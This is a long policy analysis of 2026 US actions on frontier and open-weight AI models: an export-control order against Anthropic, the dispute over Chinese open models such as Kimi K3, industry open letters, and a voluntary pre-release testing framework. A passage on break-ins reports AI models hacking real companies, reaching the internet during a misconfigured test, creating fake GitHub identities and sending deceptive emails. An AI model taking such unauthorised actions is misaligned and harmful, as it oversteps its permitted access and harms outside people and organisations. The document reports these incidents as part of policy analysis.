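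The larger difficulty is that using a model on someone else's computers may not count as an export, because the user gets answers but never the weights. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can use distillation to copy much of a model's ability from its answers, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on this argument. Export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in America a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

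These doubts did not delay the order. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but switched off the models the same evening, because the penalties applied immediately and a court case would take much longer. The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

### How the reversal fits the two views

The reversal view predicts this kind of speed. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the administration had spent a year and a half attacking AI regulation, and that ten days before the order the White House had set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Officials then imposed a licence requirement three days after a model release. Their earlier statements did not stop them, and a research finding and a telephone call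 from a large company were enough to prompt the order without a disaster or a known victim.

The order lasted only 18 days, and the people who depended on the models began to resist it almost immediately. By Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. European politicians complained that Washington could cut off their access to an important technology overnight. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement too, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

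This resistance looks like the early stage of policy feedback, but it had little to do with official praise. The security experts wanted access to a tool they had been using. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about his legal authority, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access, but did not mention the Action Plan. Some commentators did accuse the government of contradicting itself. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, for example, criticised the order as inconsistent with the administration's own policy. The Commerce Department seems to have felt some need to answer the charge, because its spokesman described the two weeks of restrictions as work to keep America "the global leader in AI". That phrase is broad enough to justify almost any decision, so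 the need to appear consistent hardly constrained the department.

The government gave up the ban after 18 days but got much of what it had wanted from it. Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised official testers earlier access, and Lutnick can bring the order back. The government could act hastily because the order, if it was a mistake, was easy to reverse. Anthropic still had the weights and could turn the models back on in a day.

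### Why the order would not work on published weights

House members asked, among other things, whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same capability. If Anthropic's tests are right, at least one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do everything described in Amazon's report. Taken literally, the concern that justified the June order applied equally to a model that BIS could not switch off.

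Export law would have given BIS little help if it had tried to restrict open weights. Export rules cover only items that are "subject to" them, and they exclude published technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without limits on passing it on. The military intelligence provision in Lutnick's letter has the same limit, so it cannot reach weights that anyone may download. The 2025 diffusion rule left out published weights for the same reason. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed the diffusion rule's control on closed weights, so the control list no longer has a separate entry for weights of any kind.

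BIS could try to rewrite the exclusion so that it no longer covers dangerous weights, but the exclusion exists partly because of the First Amendment. The Harvard Law Review essay describes it as protecting free access to information. The essay adds that the main alternative, the president's emergency power over foreign transactions, cannot be used to control "informational materials". Some courts have treated source code as speech, but weights are harder to defend as speech because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody reads weights to learn what a developer thinks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections.

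Such protections would rule out much of what made the June order fast. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish, and they generally expect clear standards, a short deadline for the decision and prompt review by a judge. Lutnick's letter had an application procedure but no criteria for approval and no end date. Anthropic's commercial service was at stake, and the company chose to negotiate. A university or small developer that wanted to publish its weights on principle might sue instead, and would have a better argument than Anthropic.

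Another objection is that controls on public files do not work. Just Security argues that trying to keep open models from particular foreigners would be porous and could damage American influence, and that governments should instead base the release rules for each model on its risks. Tech Policy Press accepts that weights spread around the world within minutes, but compares the argument against a ban to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The comparison is partly fair, because a ban could still deter American companies from hosting or selling a dangerous model and so keep it from careless users. But a ban would do much less against a foreign intelligence service, the threat Lutnick named.

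### Where control is still possible

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. The most obvious point is before release, while the weights are still on the developer's server. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit export law most clearly because they are the technology itself, whereas an answer to a user's prompt is at best a product of it. Ordering an American company not to release unpublished weights would therefore avoid the weakest part of the June order, the claim that remote access is an export.

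It would still be unclear whether a developer needs a licence to post weights online. Posting them makes them available to foreigners, which looks like an export, but it also publishes them, which takes them outside the rules. The government would argue that the licence requirement applied before the upload, while the developer would argue that the law does not regulate publication at all. Until a court decides, a letter would work mainly because few companies would risk criminal penalties by defying it.

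Governments can also restrict what developers need before they build a model. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the data centre rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, so the agency has now claimed more authority over chips, as it did over models in June. Closed developers can make distillation harder by watching for customers who send huge numbers of systematic queries. These measures can delay a foreign open model but give no control over its release. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of the most advanced AI, and that the United States would do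 better to regulate its use at home.

### A timing example

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its closed model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety framework. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated that two leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If the same lag holds for Astra, an open model of similar ability would appear between early January and early April 2027. The institute's older estimate of six to ten months would move this to between March and July.

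These dates are rough. Models that score alike on the institute's cyber tasks may still differ on the hardest attacks, the ones that matter for a Critical rating. OpenAI also assigns the rating itself, using its own definition. A lag measured on earlier models could shorten if distillation improves or lengthen if chips become harder to get.

Suppose that an American developer publishes the open model on 1 January and the government moves as fast as it did in June, so the order arrives on 4 January. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second can download it in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. In the three days before the order, one such connection could download about 32 complete copies, and everyone who receives a copy can pass it on. In June, Anthropic ended public access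 less than five hours after the letter, and no user had a copy to keep.

Even an order on the first evening after release would come too late, so the government has to act before 1 January to have any effect on the model itself. On the shorter estimate, that leaves it four months from Astra's rating, which is enough time if the developer is American and tells the government what it plans to publish. The June talks took 18 days and concerned a model that testers already had. If the developer is Chinese, there may be no warning, and a letter from the commerce secretary would have little force.

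An order blocking an open model before publication would also be harder to justify than the June order. Amazon found the flaw in Fable 5 after the government had tested and approved the model, and Anthropic could then repair the safeguards. With an open model, officials would have to predict the danger from pre-release tests, before anyone had misused the model. They would face fewer angry users, because nobody would yet depend on it. But they would again be overruling a developer's decision on whether to release a model, which the Action Plan had called "fundamentally up to the developer". That statement covers closed models too, and it did not stop Lutnick in June. A company that wanted to publish its weights, however, could also cite the plan's praise for open models, which Anthropic could not do for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

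## The July 2026 dispute over banning Chinese open models

On 16 July 2026, sixteen days after Lutnick withdrew the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Once the weights were public, Lutnick's department could not shut the model off by sending a letter. Within about a week of the announcement, cabinet members were weighing sanctions on Chinese developers. By early August the administration had set the idea aside, after hundreds of technology companies objected. Of the American events since the Action Plan, this dispute comes closest to testing whether the people who gain from open models can block a restriction.

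### Kimi K3 and the proposed measures

In *Kimi K3*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert called K3 clearly the strongest open model released so far. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked third on one widely used index, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while costing less than either. Lambert estimated that the lead of closed models over open ones, or of American models over Chinese ones, had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine.

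US officials discussed restricting Chinese open models in 2025, before K3, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* (2026), which relays an Axios report. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about them. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Commerce also circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models that summer, at about the time another part of the government published the Action Plan. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation blocked these proposals. By July 2026, some of those officials had left, and officials concerned with national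 security had gained influence.

In the week after K3 appeared, Michael Kratsios, one of the Action Plan's three authors, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested sanctions the same day. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use.

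WIRED described Bessent as perhaps the most aggressive of the group. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also took a hard line, while Lutnick held a middle position and looked for ways to encourage American labs to publish their own models. David Sacks, who no longer had a formal post but still had influence with the president, wanted the government to leave open models alone. A senior official called the dispute "an argument with ten sides". None of these people seems to have proposed restricting American open models.

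Kratsios's accusation was also open to doubt. Lambert thought distillation could have contributed only a little to K3. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total before K3 appeared, leaving little time to copy it on a large scale, although developers can add distilled data late in training.

### The letter of 24 July

On 23 July nearly 200 startups asked the White House not to restrict Chinese models. The next day 25 companies and organisations published an open letter. Its original version survives as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X, but according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft had organised it.

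The signatories compare open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet and many military and federal systems. They argue that American leadership depends more on spreading AI through factories, hospitals and small businesses than on having the best model. Open weights help, they say, because a startup or university can adapt an existing model instead of training one, and can save the most expensive models for the hardest problems. The signatories also expect more competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and want customers to be able to change suppliers without losing what they have built.

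The signatories also argue that open weights can make AI safer. They say closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". With open weights, many researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards. The signatories concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of released weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use advanced AI.

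This shows that defenders benefit from open models, but not that they benefit more than attackers do. Which side benefits more depends on who would otherwise go without, a question that Commey's model of waiting times also left open. The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is workable for a closed model because the developer can withdraw the model once the harm is clear. For an open model, it would allow a restriction only after the dangerous weights were already on thousands of machines.

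The letter asks the government for four things:

- more computing power for startups and researchers
- investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods
- no "premature restrictions" on open models
- targeted rules against unlawful copying of closed models that leave ordinary distillation alone

The word "premature" leaves room for a later restriction, but the signatories do not say what would make one timely. The request on distillation responds directly to Kratsios, but Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the companies did not mention China or Moonshot.

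Much of this resembles the Action Plan, published a year and a day earlier. Both documents link openness to American leadership, startups' independence from closed providers and organisations' control of sensitive data, and both include government help for researchers who need computing power. However, the signatories never mention or quote the plan, and they don't use the phrase "American values" or the plan's sentence leaving release decisions to the developer. If they thought the endorsement bound officials, this was the obvious time to say so. They may have done so in private, or thought it unwise to accuse the administration of inconsistency in public. The similarity is weak evidence that the plan influenced the signatories, because the industry had helped to shape the plan.

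### Who signed

The signature list grew so quickly that press reports give very different totals. Nvidia's copy has the original 25 names, among them Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and a16z. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* gives 77, a figure from about 27 July, although its wording could suggest that all 77 signed on the first day. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reported "more than 50" on 28 July. Willison counted 235 on 2 August. For 3 August, the list hosted with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 273 names, consistent with Microsoft's stated total of more than 270.

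Google and OpenAI had not signed by 24 July but did so over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Amazon and SpaceX also signed later. Anthropic did not sign.

Nvidia launched a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July to promote open models for cyber defence. Axios reported more than 25 founding members besides SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines. The Decoder reported more than 230 members, but that figure is probably for the letter, which had almost exactly that many signatures a few days later.

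The list is good evidence that open models had many organised beneficiaries by the summer of 2026. It includes chipmakers, cloud companies, security firms, investors and consumer businesses such as Uber and DoorDash. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, also signed, although the letter was about American leadership. So did Interconnects, which made Lambert a party to the dispute he analysed. But no hospital, university or traditional bank signed, and objections from these users outside the technology business would best show that society had come to depend on open weights.

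It is less clear whether the endorsement created this coalition. Meta, a16z and Hugging Face had argued against restrictions long before July 2025. The others apparently joined because of the threat of a ban, which had also mobilised opponents of California's SB 1047. Many of the companies were also defending their use of cheap Chinese models, which the Action Plan had never encouraged.

### Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic

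Nvidia sells chips across the industry, so it gains from any model people run. Huang had called Chinese models "excellent", and when Nvidia launched its alliance, it described open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It also acknowledged that the world needs closed models, whose developers are among its largest customers.

OpenAI's position is less clear. The New York Times reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. On the day the letter appeared, Sam Altman said he was "glad to see" the support for open weights, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, and OpenAI signed within days. OpenAI told the Times that both open and closed models have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. These positions are compatible because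 the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions and accepts action against unlawful copying.

In *Our position on open-weights models*, published on 27 July, Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic refused to sign. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States, which it could do without publishing any weights. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open models may be riskier here, but he argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

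Amodei supports three measures instead: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He agreed with the letter on access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He worried that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

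The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* called the statement ambiguous. Amodei praised open models that "don't have dangerous capabilities" but did not say what should happen to a model that fails his proposed tests. If the government could block its release, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on the most dangerous open models, though not on open models as a category. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* was harsher. It argued that AI companies accused of training on pirated books are badly placed to complain about distillation, and that worrying about which state holds a capability is a matter of American policy rather than safety.

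The Times report and Amodei's denial can both be accurate. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back Chinese competitors without banning any models, and they would also protect Anthropic's revenue as it prepares to sell shares to the public. That commercial interest doesn't make its testing proposal wrong, and the tests would apply to Anthropic's own models too. The proposal is close to NTIA's 2024 idea of tests that could lead to action, which the Action Plan had dropped.

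### Why the administration stepped back

The New York Times credited the outcry from Silicon Valley with the administration's shift toward making American models more competitive. The order of events is consistent with that account. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied through private messages and calls while the letter gathered signatures, and on 4 August the administration left open models out of its voluntary testing framework.

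The letter may not deserve all the credit. Officials had dropped similar measures in 2025 because colleagues disagreed, without any such campaign. Lutnick was already playing down K3 on 23 July, writing that his staff had found it weaker than the leading American models on key tests. Sacks agreed the same day and called for an end to "the Kimi Panic". But private lobbying had begun by then, so it is unclear from the dates how much effect it had compared with officials who opposed restriction anyway.

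Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, planned for September, gave the administration another reason to wait. Industry officials told the Times that they expected no hard measures before it. Bessent's role complicates this explanation, since he was in charge of trade relations with China and was also the one threatening sanctions. He may have wanted a threat to bargain with, in which case he didn't need to carry it out. Officials will probably return to the proposals after the visit if it was the main obstacle, but probably not if industry opposition was.

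The government's legal tools were poorly suited to an outright ban. Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that such a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. The Entity List mainly limits what Americans may send to a listed company, so listing Moonshot would not by itself make it illegal to download its weights. Sanctions would rest on the president's emergency powers, which have an exemption for informational materials.

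A ban on cloud companies hosting K3 would have been much easier to enforce than a ban on the model file. K3 needs so much hardware that most American companies would have to run it on somebody else's servers, and Washington can pressure the few large American cloud providers within a day. Legal weakness therefore explains only why officials gave up on controlling the file, and they must have had another reason for giving up on controlling the hosted service.

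Commercial rivalry explains who took which side. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and cheap open models threatened their margins. Chipmakers and cloud companies wanted as many models as possible. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, told the Times the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", mostly about money, with security added on. The rivalry alone does not explain why the restrictions failed, since both sides had money at stake. But it may have made the security argument easier to dismiss, because the companies making that argument stood to gain from a ban.

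The administration probably retreated because industry opposition made hard measures difficult to adopt, the summit made it easy to wait, and officials had never agreed on such measures. The retreat may also have been smaller than it looked. A source told Axios (*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026) that the real effort was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and consisted of procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models. Officials could do all of this without an announcement and continue after the dispute had left the news.

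### Chinese models and the missing danger threshold

Nobody in Washington was trying to ban open weights as such, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The debate was about Chinese models, most of which are open. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration backed open-weight models and accused Chinese companies of theft in the same week. The Action Plan's appeal to American values already allowed for both positions, so the dispute put little pressure on the endorsement.

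K3 alarmed Washington because it was cheap, allegedly copied, and nearly as good as the best American models in areas other than cybersecurity, not because it had crossed a danger threshold. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials' concerns included a crippling cyberattack, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found it easy to get round the cyber safeguards on Chinese open models. But a week after K3's release, a Semafor columnist judged that it was nowhere near the top models at finding security flaws. The most serious AI security incident that month, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's models.

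The companies therefore won an argument about competition, over a model that few experts considered especially dangerous. They might do much worse if a test showed that an American open model could help a novice make a weapon. Lambert, who defended K3, thought that even an open release of Claude Mythos would do relatively little harm. But he expected later models to be riskier and thought it much safer to keep the strongest models closed for several months. An alliance that includes people with this view might not unite against every restriction.

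On 1 September Lutnick, still confident, told Axios that China's open models "study off" American ones and that a student cannot overtake the teacher he is learning from (*Lutnick's G20 summit flex*, 2026). By that reasoning K3 was no emergency, but Lutnick was talking about who leads the AI race, and a model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous.

### What the Action Plan's drafter said afterwards

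Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Action Plan, later left the White House and announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team. In an interview that month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he called himself "a spiritual supporter of open source" but described the economics and the national security realities as "pretty rough" in the near to medium term. He still hoped that the large American labs would publish some models, and he was more optimistic about open models for robots. Earlier, he had told Interconnects that he guessed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was "probably profoundly good for open weight AI" in the long run.

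On 17 July, the day after K3 appeared, Ball posted a longer comment on X, which onusoz (2026) copied in full. He thought K3 was very good and, like Lambert, did not believe that distillation explained its quality. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down by discouraging investment in new models, and thought that a world dominated by them would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) attributed to an OpenAI executive a warning about a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese technology, but in Ball's post the phrase describes AI provided by the state. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that both of his claims misunderstood how markets create value.

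His fifth point matters most for the question of commitment. Ball guessed that the administration would eventually decide that its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models. Agencies could do this without a ban by issuing informal warnings, for instance about possible backdoors, until regulated companies backed off, and the warnings "needn't be that well justified". *AI Confusion*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, treats this as a policy he advocated. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* treats it as a prediction that closely matched what officials were reportedly considering. Ball's wording supports both readings. He presented the idea as a guess about the government, but he also called it the best strategy and described a "happy middle ground" in which cloud companies would still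 host the models.

This is much less favorable to open models than the Action Plan, but it isn't a clear reversal. Ball wrote that he might be fine with open models at K3's level of risk, and he ridiculed the idea of banning open source. Hostility to Chinese models was also consistent with the plan. Ball's new employer had an interest in weaker competition, although he keeps the right to publish his own opinions. He was also only one of the plan's drafters. Of the plan's named authors, Sacks defended open models throughout, and Kratsios attacked Moonshot while the administration continued to support openness.

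Ball's account of writing the plan suggests that he never expected it to have one fixed meaning. He told the interviewer that he had written it for officials in 2025 and also for the same people later, when they would take advanced AI more seriously, and that he hoped they would then read it "in a totally different way". He also described a strategy very like policy feedback, though for AI in general. He argued that if every bank, university and large industry depended on AI, the AI industry would have many more allies against a government that wanted to take control of it.

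## Open models in the government testing framework of 2026

While cabinet members argued over Chinese models in July 2026, other officials were designing a system for testing powerful new models before release. On 4 August they told the leading AI companies that the system would not cover open-weight models, and eight days later WIRED reported that they planned to change this.

### The order of 2 June

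Trump ordered the system in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

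The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government up to 30 days of access to it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. Under the order, the access period runs up to the day the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners. That would normally be before public release, which some press accounts describe as the end of the period.

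This gave the government a danger threshold, which the Action Plan had lacked, but the threshold is secret and covers only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. Nothing follows automatically when a model crosses the threshold. NTIA proposed in 2024 that officials consider restrictions when a model crosses a threshold, but under this framework a crossing leads to an invitation to share the model.

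Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or publishing AI models. That statement does not limit the powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later the commerce secretary used one of them, export control, to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

The industry helped make the order mild. According to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026), an early draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, and companies pushed for 14. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day, after David Sacks phoned to warn him that it would slow innovation. The call surprised White House staff who thought Sacks supported the order. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic praised the final version.

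Even so, Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) described the order as a shift by a president who had favoured leaving the technology sector alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had already been voluntarily submitting models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. In May the department announced similar agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft, though the details later disappeared from its website. The main change is that an intelligence agency now takes the lead and decides which models matter, while Commerce has only a consulting role.

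Trump did not mention open weights in the order. He referred to "AI models" in general, so the NSA could designate an open model as easily as a closed one. The officials who wrote the framework added the exemption later.

### The break-ins

By the time they had finished, several developers had disclosed that their models had attacked real companies. In the largest case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Anthropic then disclosed break-ins by its own models.

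Meta followed in the week of the White House meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet during a security test because Irregular, an outside testing company, had set up the test wrongly. The model then found a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment, a distinction that matters to engineers trying to prevent a repeat.

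The same week, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their main cyber safeguards. It noted that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so the count overstates the number of separate problems.

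These incidents made the framework more urgent but did not cause it. Trump signed the order before any of the July incidents, and *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, traces the effort to April, when Anthropic warned how good its Mythos model was at finding software flaws. A government review shortly before release would have done little to prevent the break-ins, because they happened while developers and evaluators were testing the models. The framework may help slightly. Nolan reports that submitted models will be kept in high-security environments and that the company's own employees will have limited access during the review.

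### What officials told companies on 4 August

The 60 days ran out on Saturday 1 August. The following Monday the White House said the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On Tuesday officials went through the framework with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Everything known about its contents comes from people familiar with those discussions, most of them anonymous.

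They said a model falls under the framework if it is closed, has state-of-the-art hacking ability and presents a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined what counts as state-of-the-art hacking ability or a national security risk. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and a mix of officials, rather than one agency, will run the reviews.

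The framework is voluntary, but companies may not feel free to ignore it. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that executives thought skipping the review was risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem. He expected that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not.

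Press reports differed on which open models were exempt. Ramkumar wrote that officials had exempted open models made by US companies. Bloomberg's sources said Chinese open models would not be tested. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, a Reuters report, did not distinguish by country and named Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples of open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three sources for a general exemption. CNN's *Open vs. closed* reported that the framework left out Chinese open models entirely.

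These accounts differ mostly in which part of the same rule each reporter emphasised. Ramkumar also wrote that only closed American models had to go through testing, so every other model is outside the framework, whoever made it. An explicit exemption would matter only to American developers, because nobody expected Moonshot or DeepSeek to give an unreleased model to American intelligence officials.

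The reports also differed on whether the exemption was permanent. Reuters and Bloomberg mentioned no later change. CNN said open models were out "at least for now". Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American coverage, added that open models might have to undergo review if they made a breakthrough in capability. Mitchell reported on 5 August that officials had told industry at the meeting that they were considering adding open models. Her sources, like Xinhua's, suggest that officials presented the exemption as provisional from the start. Reuters and Bloomberg may not have mentioned this because their sources described only the current rule.

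### The reported change of plan

WIRED first reported a firmer plan on 12 August. According to *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a Russian article on the report, WIRED cited people familiar with the discussions and a White House representative. Under the plan, officials would add open models to the testing framework once they matched the strongest closed ones, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. WIRED expected the change in the coming months. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) commented that this would reverse, or at least soften, what officials had told companies earlier that month.

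As of mid-August, the White House had published no revised text, threshold or list of open models, and had not announced a start. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not released even the August version. Officials could therefore have added open models without the public knowing.

The exemption creates less lock-in because it is unpublished, so officials can change it by telling a few companies at a meeting. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the framework, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the decision to withhold it. Trahan is also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would move oversight of advanced AI to a civilian-led federal framework.

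Other policy documents gave open weights little support that month. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) reviewed the White House's new national security technology strategy, which lists 15 critical areas and 12 subfields of AI. The 24-page strategy mentions neither open weights nor open-source software. It does not present its list as complete, and the White House science office still had to deliver a separate AI plan. But a government strongly committed to open models would probably have mentioned them in the strategy.

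The White House reached an accord with AI companies on 29 September, and a new government office for AI followed in October. The accord binds only the companies that join it, so it gives the government no control over a Chinese developer's releases. The new office will not affect open models until it has a policy to apply to them.

### Why open-model companies might want to be tested

Leaving open models out spares the companies that publish them a delay of up to a month and the cost of dealing with several agencies, which may help them catch up with the leaders. But Nolan found that some smaller and open-source developers were unhappy and worried that customers would see closed models as "government-approved" and choose them for that reason. Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model at all.

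The worry makes sense given who buys open models. Pierre Stock of Mistral, a French developer of open models, told CNN that companies in regulated industries such as finance are especially keen on open models because they can adapt them to their own security needs. PYMNTS likewise pointed to banks and payment firms that want control over cost and over where their data is stored. These customers are also the most likely to have compliance departments that ask what a regulator would think, so a developer whose model the government has tested has an advantage over one whose model was exempt.

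Inclusion could also protect a developer from the government. Anthropic's experience in June showed that a model could lose its market overnight if officials became alarmed. A prior test would not rule that out, since the government had also helped test Fable 5, but a developer with no test result would have less evidence in its defence. Open developers might also get early warning of how dangerous their model is, because the agencies can share benchmark assessments with them.

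If many open-model companies come to think this way, the exemption will lead them to push for its removal, which is the opposite of what the lock-in view predicts. But they would be pushing for a test that gives them a useful certificate, and they would probably fight one that might stop them from publishing.

### Why officials left open models out

The 2025 endorsement probably played a small part in the exemption. At a conference in Las Vegas that week, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions of it, which closely matches the Action Plan. But he was arguing against regulating any AI, and warned that rules would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials wrote them. In the CNA, Straits Times and CNN accounts, no official gives the plan as the reason for the exemption. Officials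 also told companies at the same meeting that open models might be included later, which they would be unlikely to do if they felt bound by the plan.

The plan would not have prevented voluntary testing, because both leave the decision on release to the developer. So the episode shows little about how much the endorsement would constrain a government that wanted to stop a release.

Recent lobbying may have mattered more than a year-old document. Mitchell notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a leading American publisher of open models, met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the week before the framework came out, while the industry's open letter was still gathering signatures. The break-ins strengthened the case for open models. According to CNN, supporters such as Huang held that the incidents showed the danger of relying on a few closed systems, and Hugging Face had needed a Chinese open model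 to investigate the attack on itself. Visible harm can lead to new restrictions, but here the best organised group used it to argue for openness.

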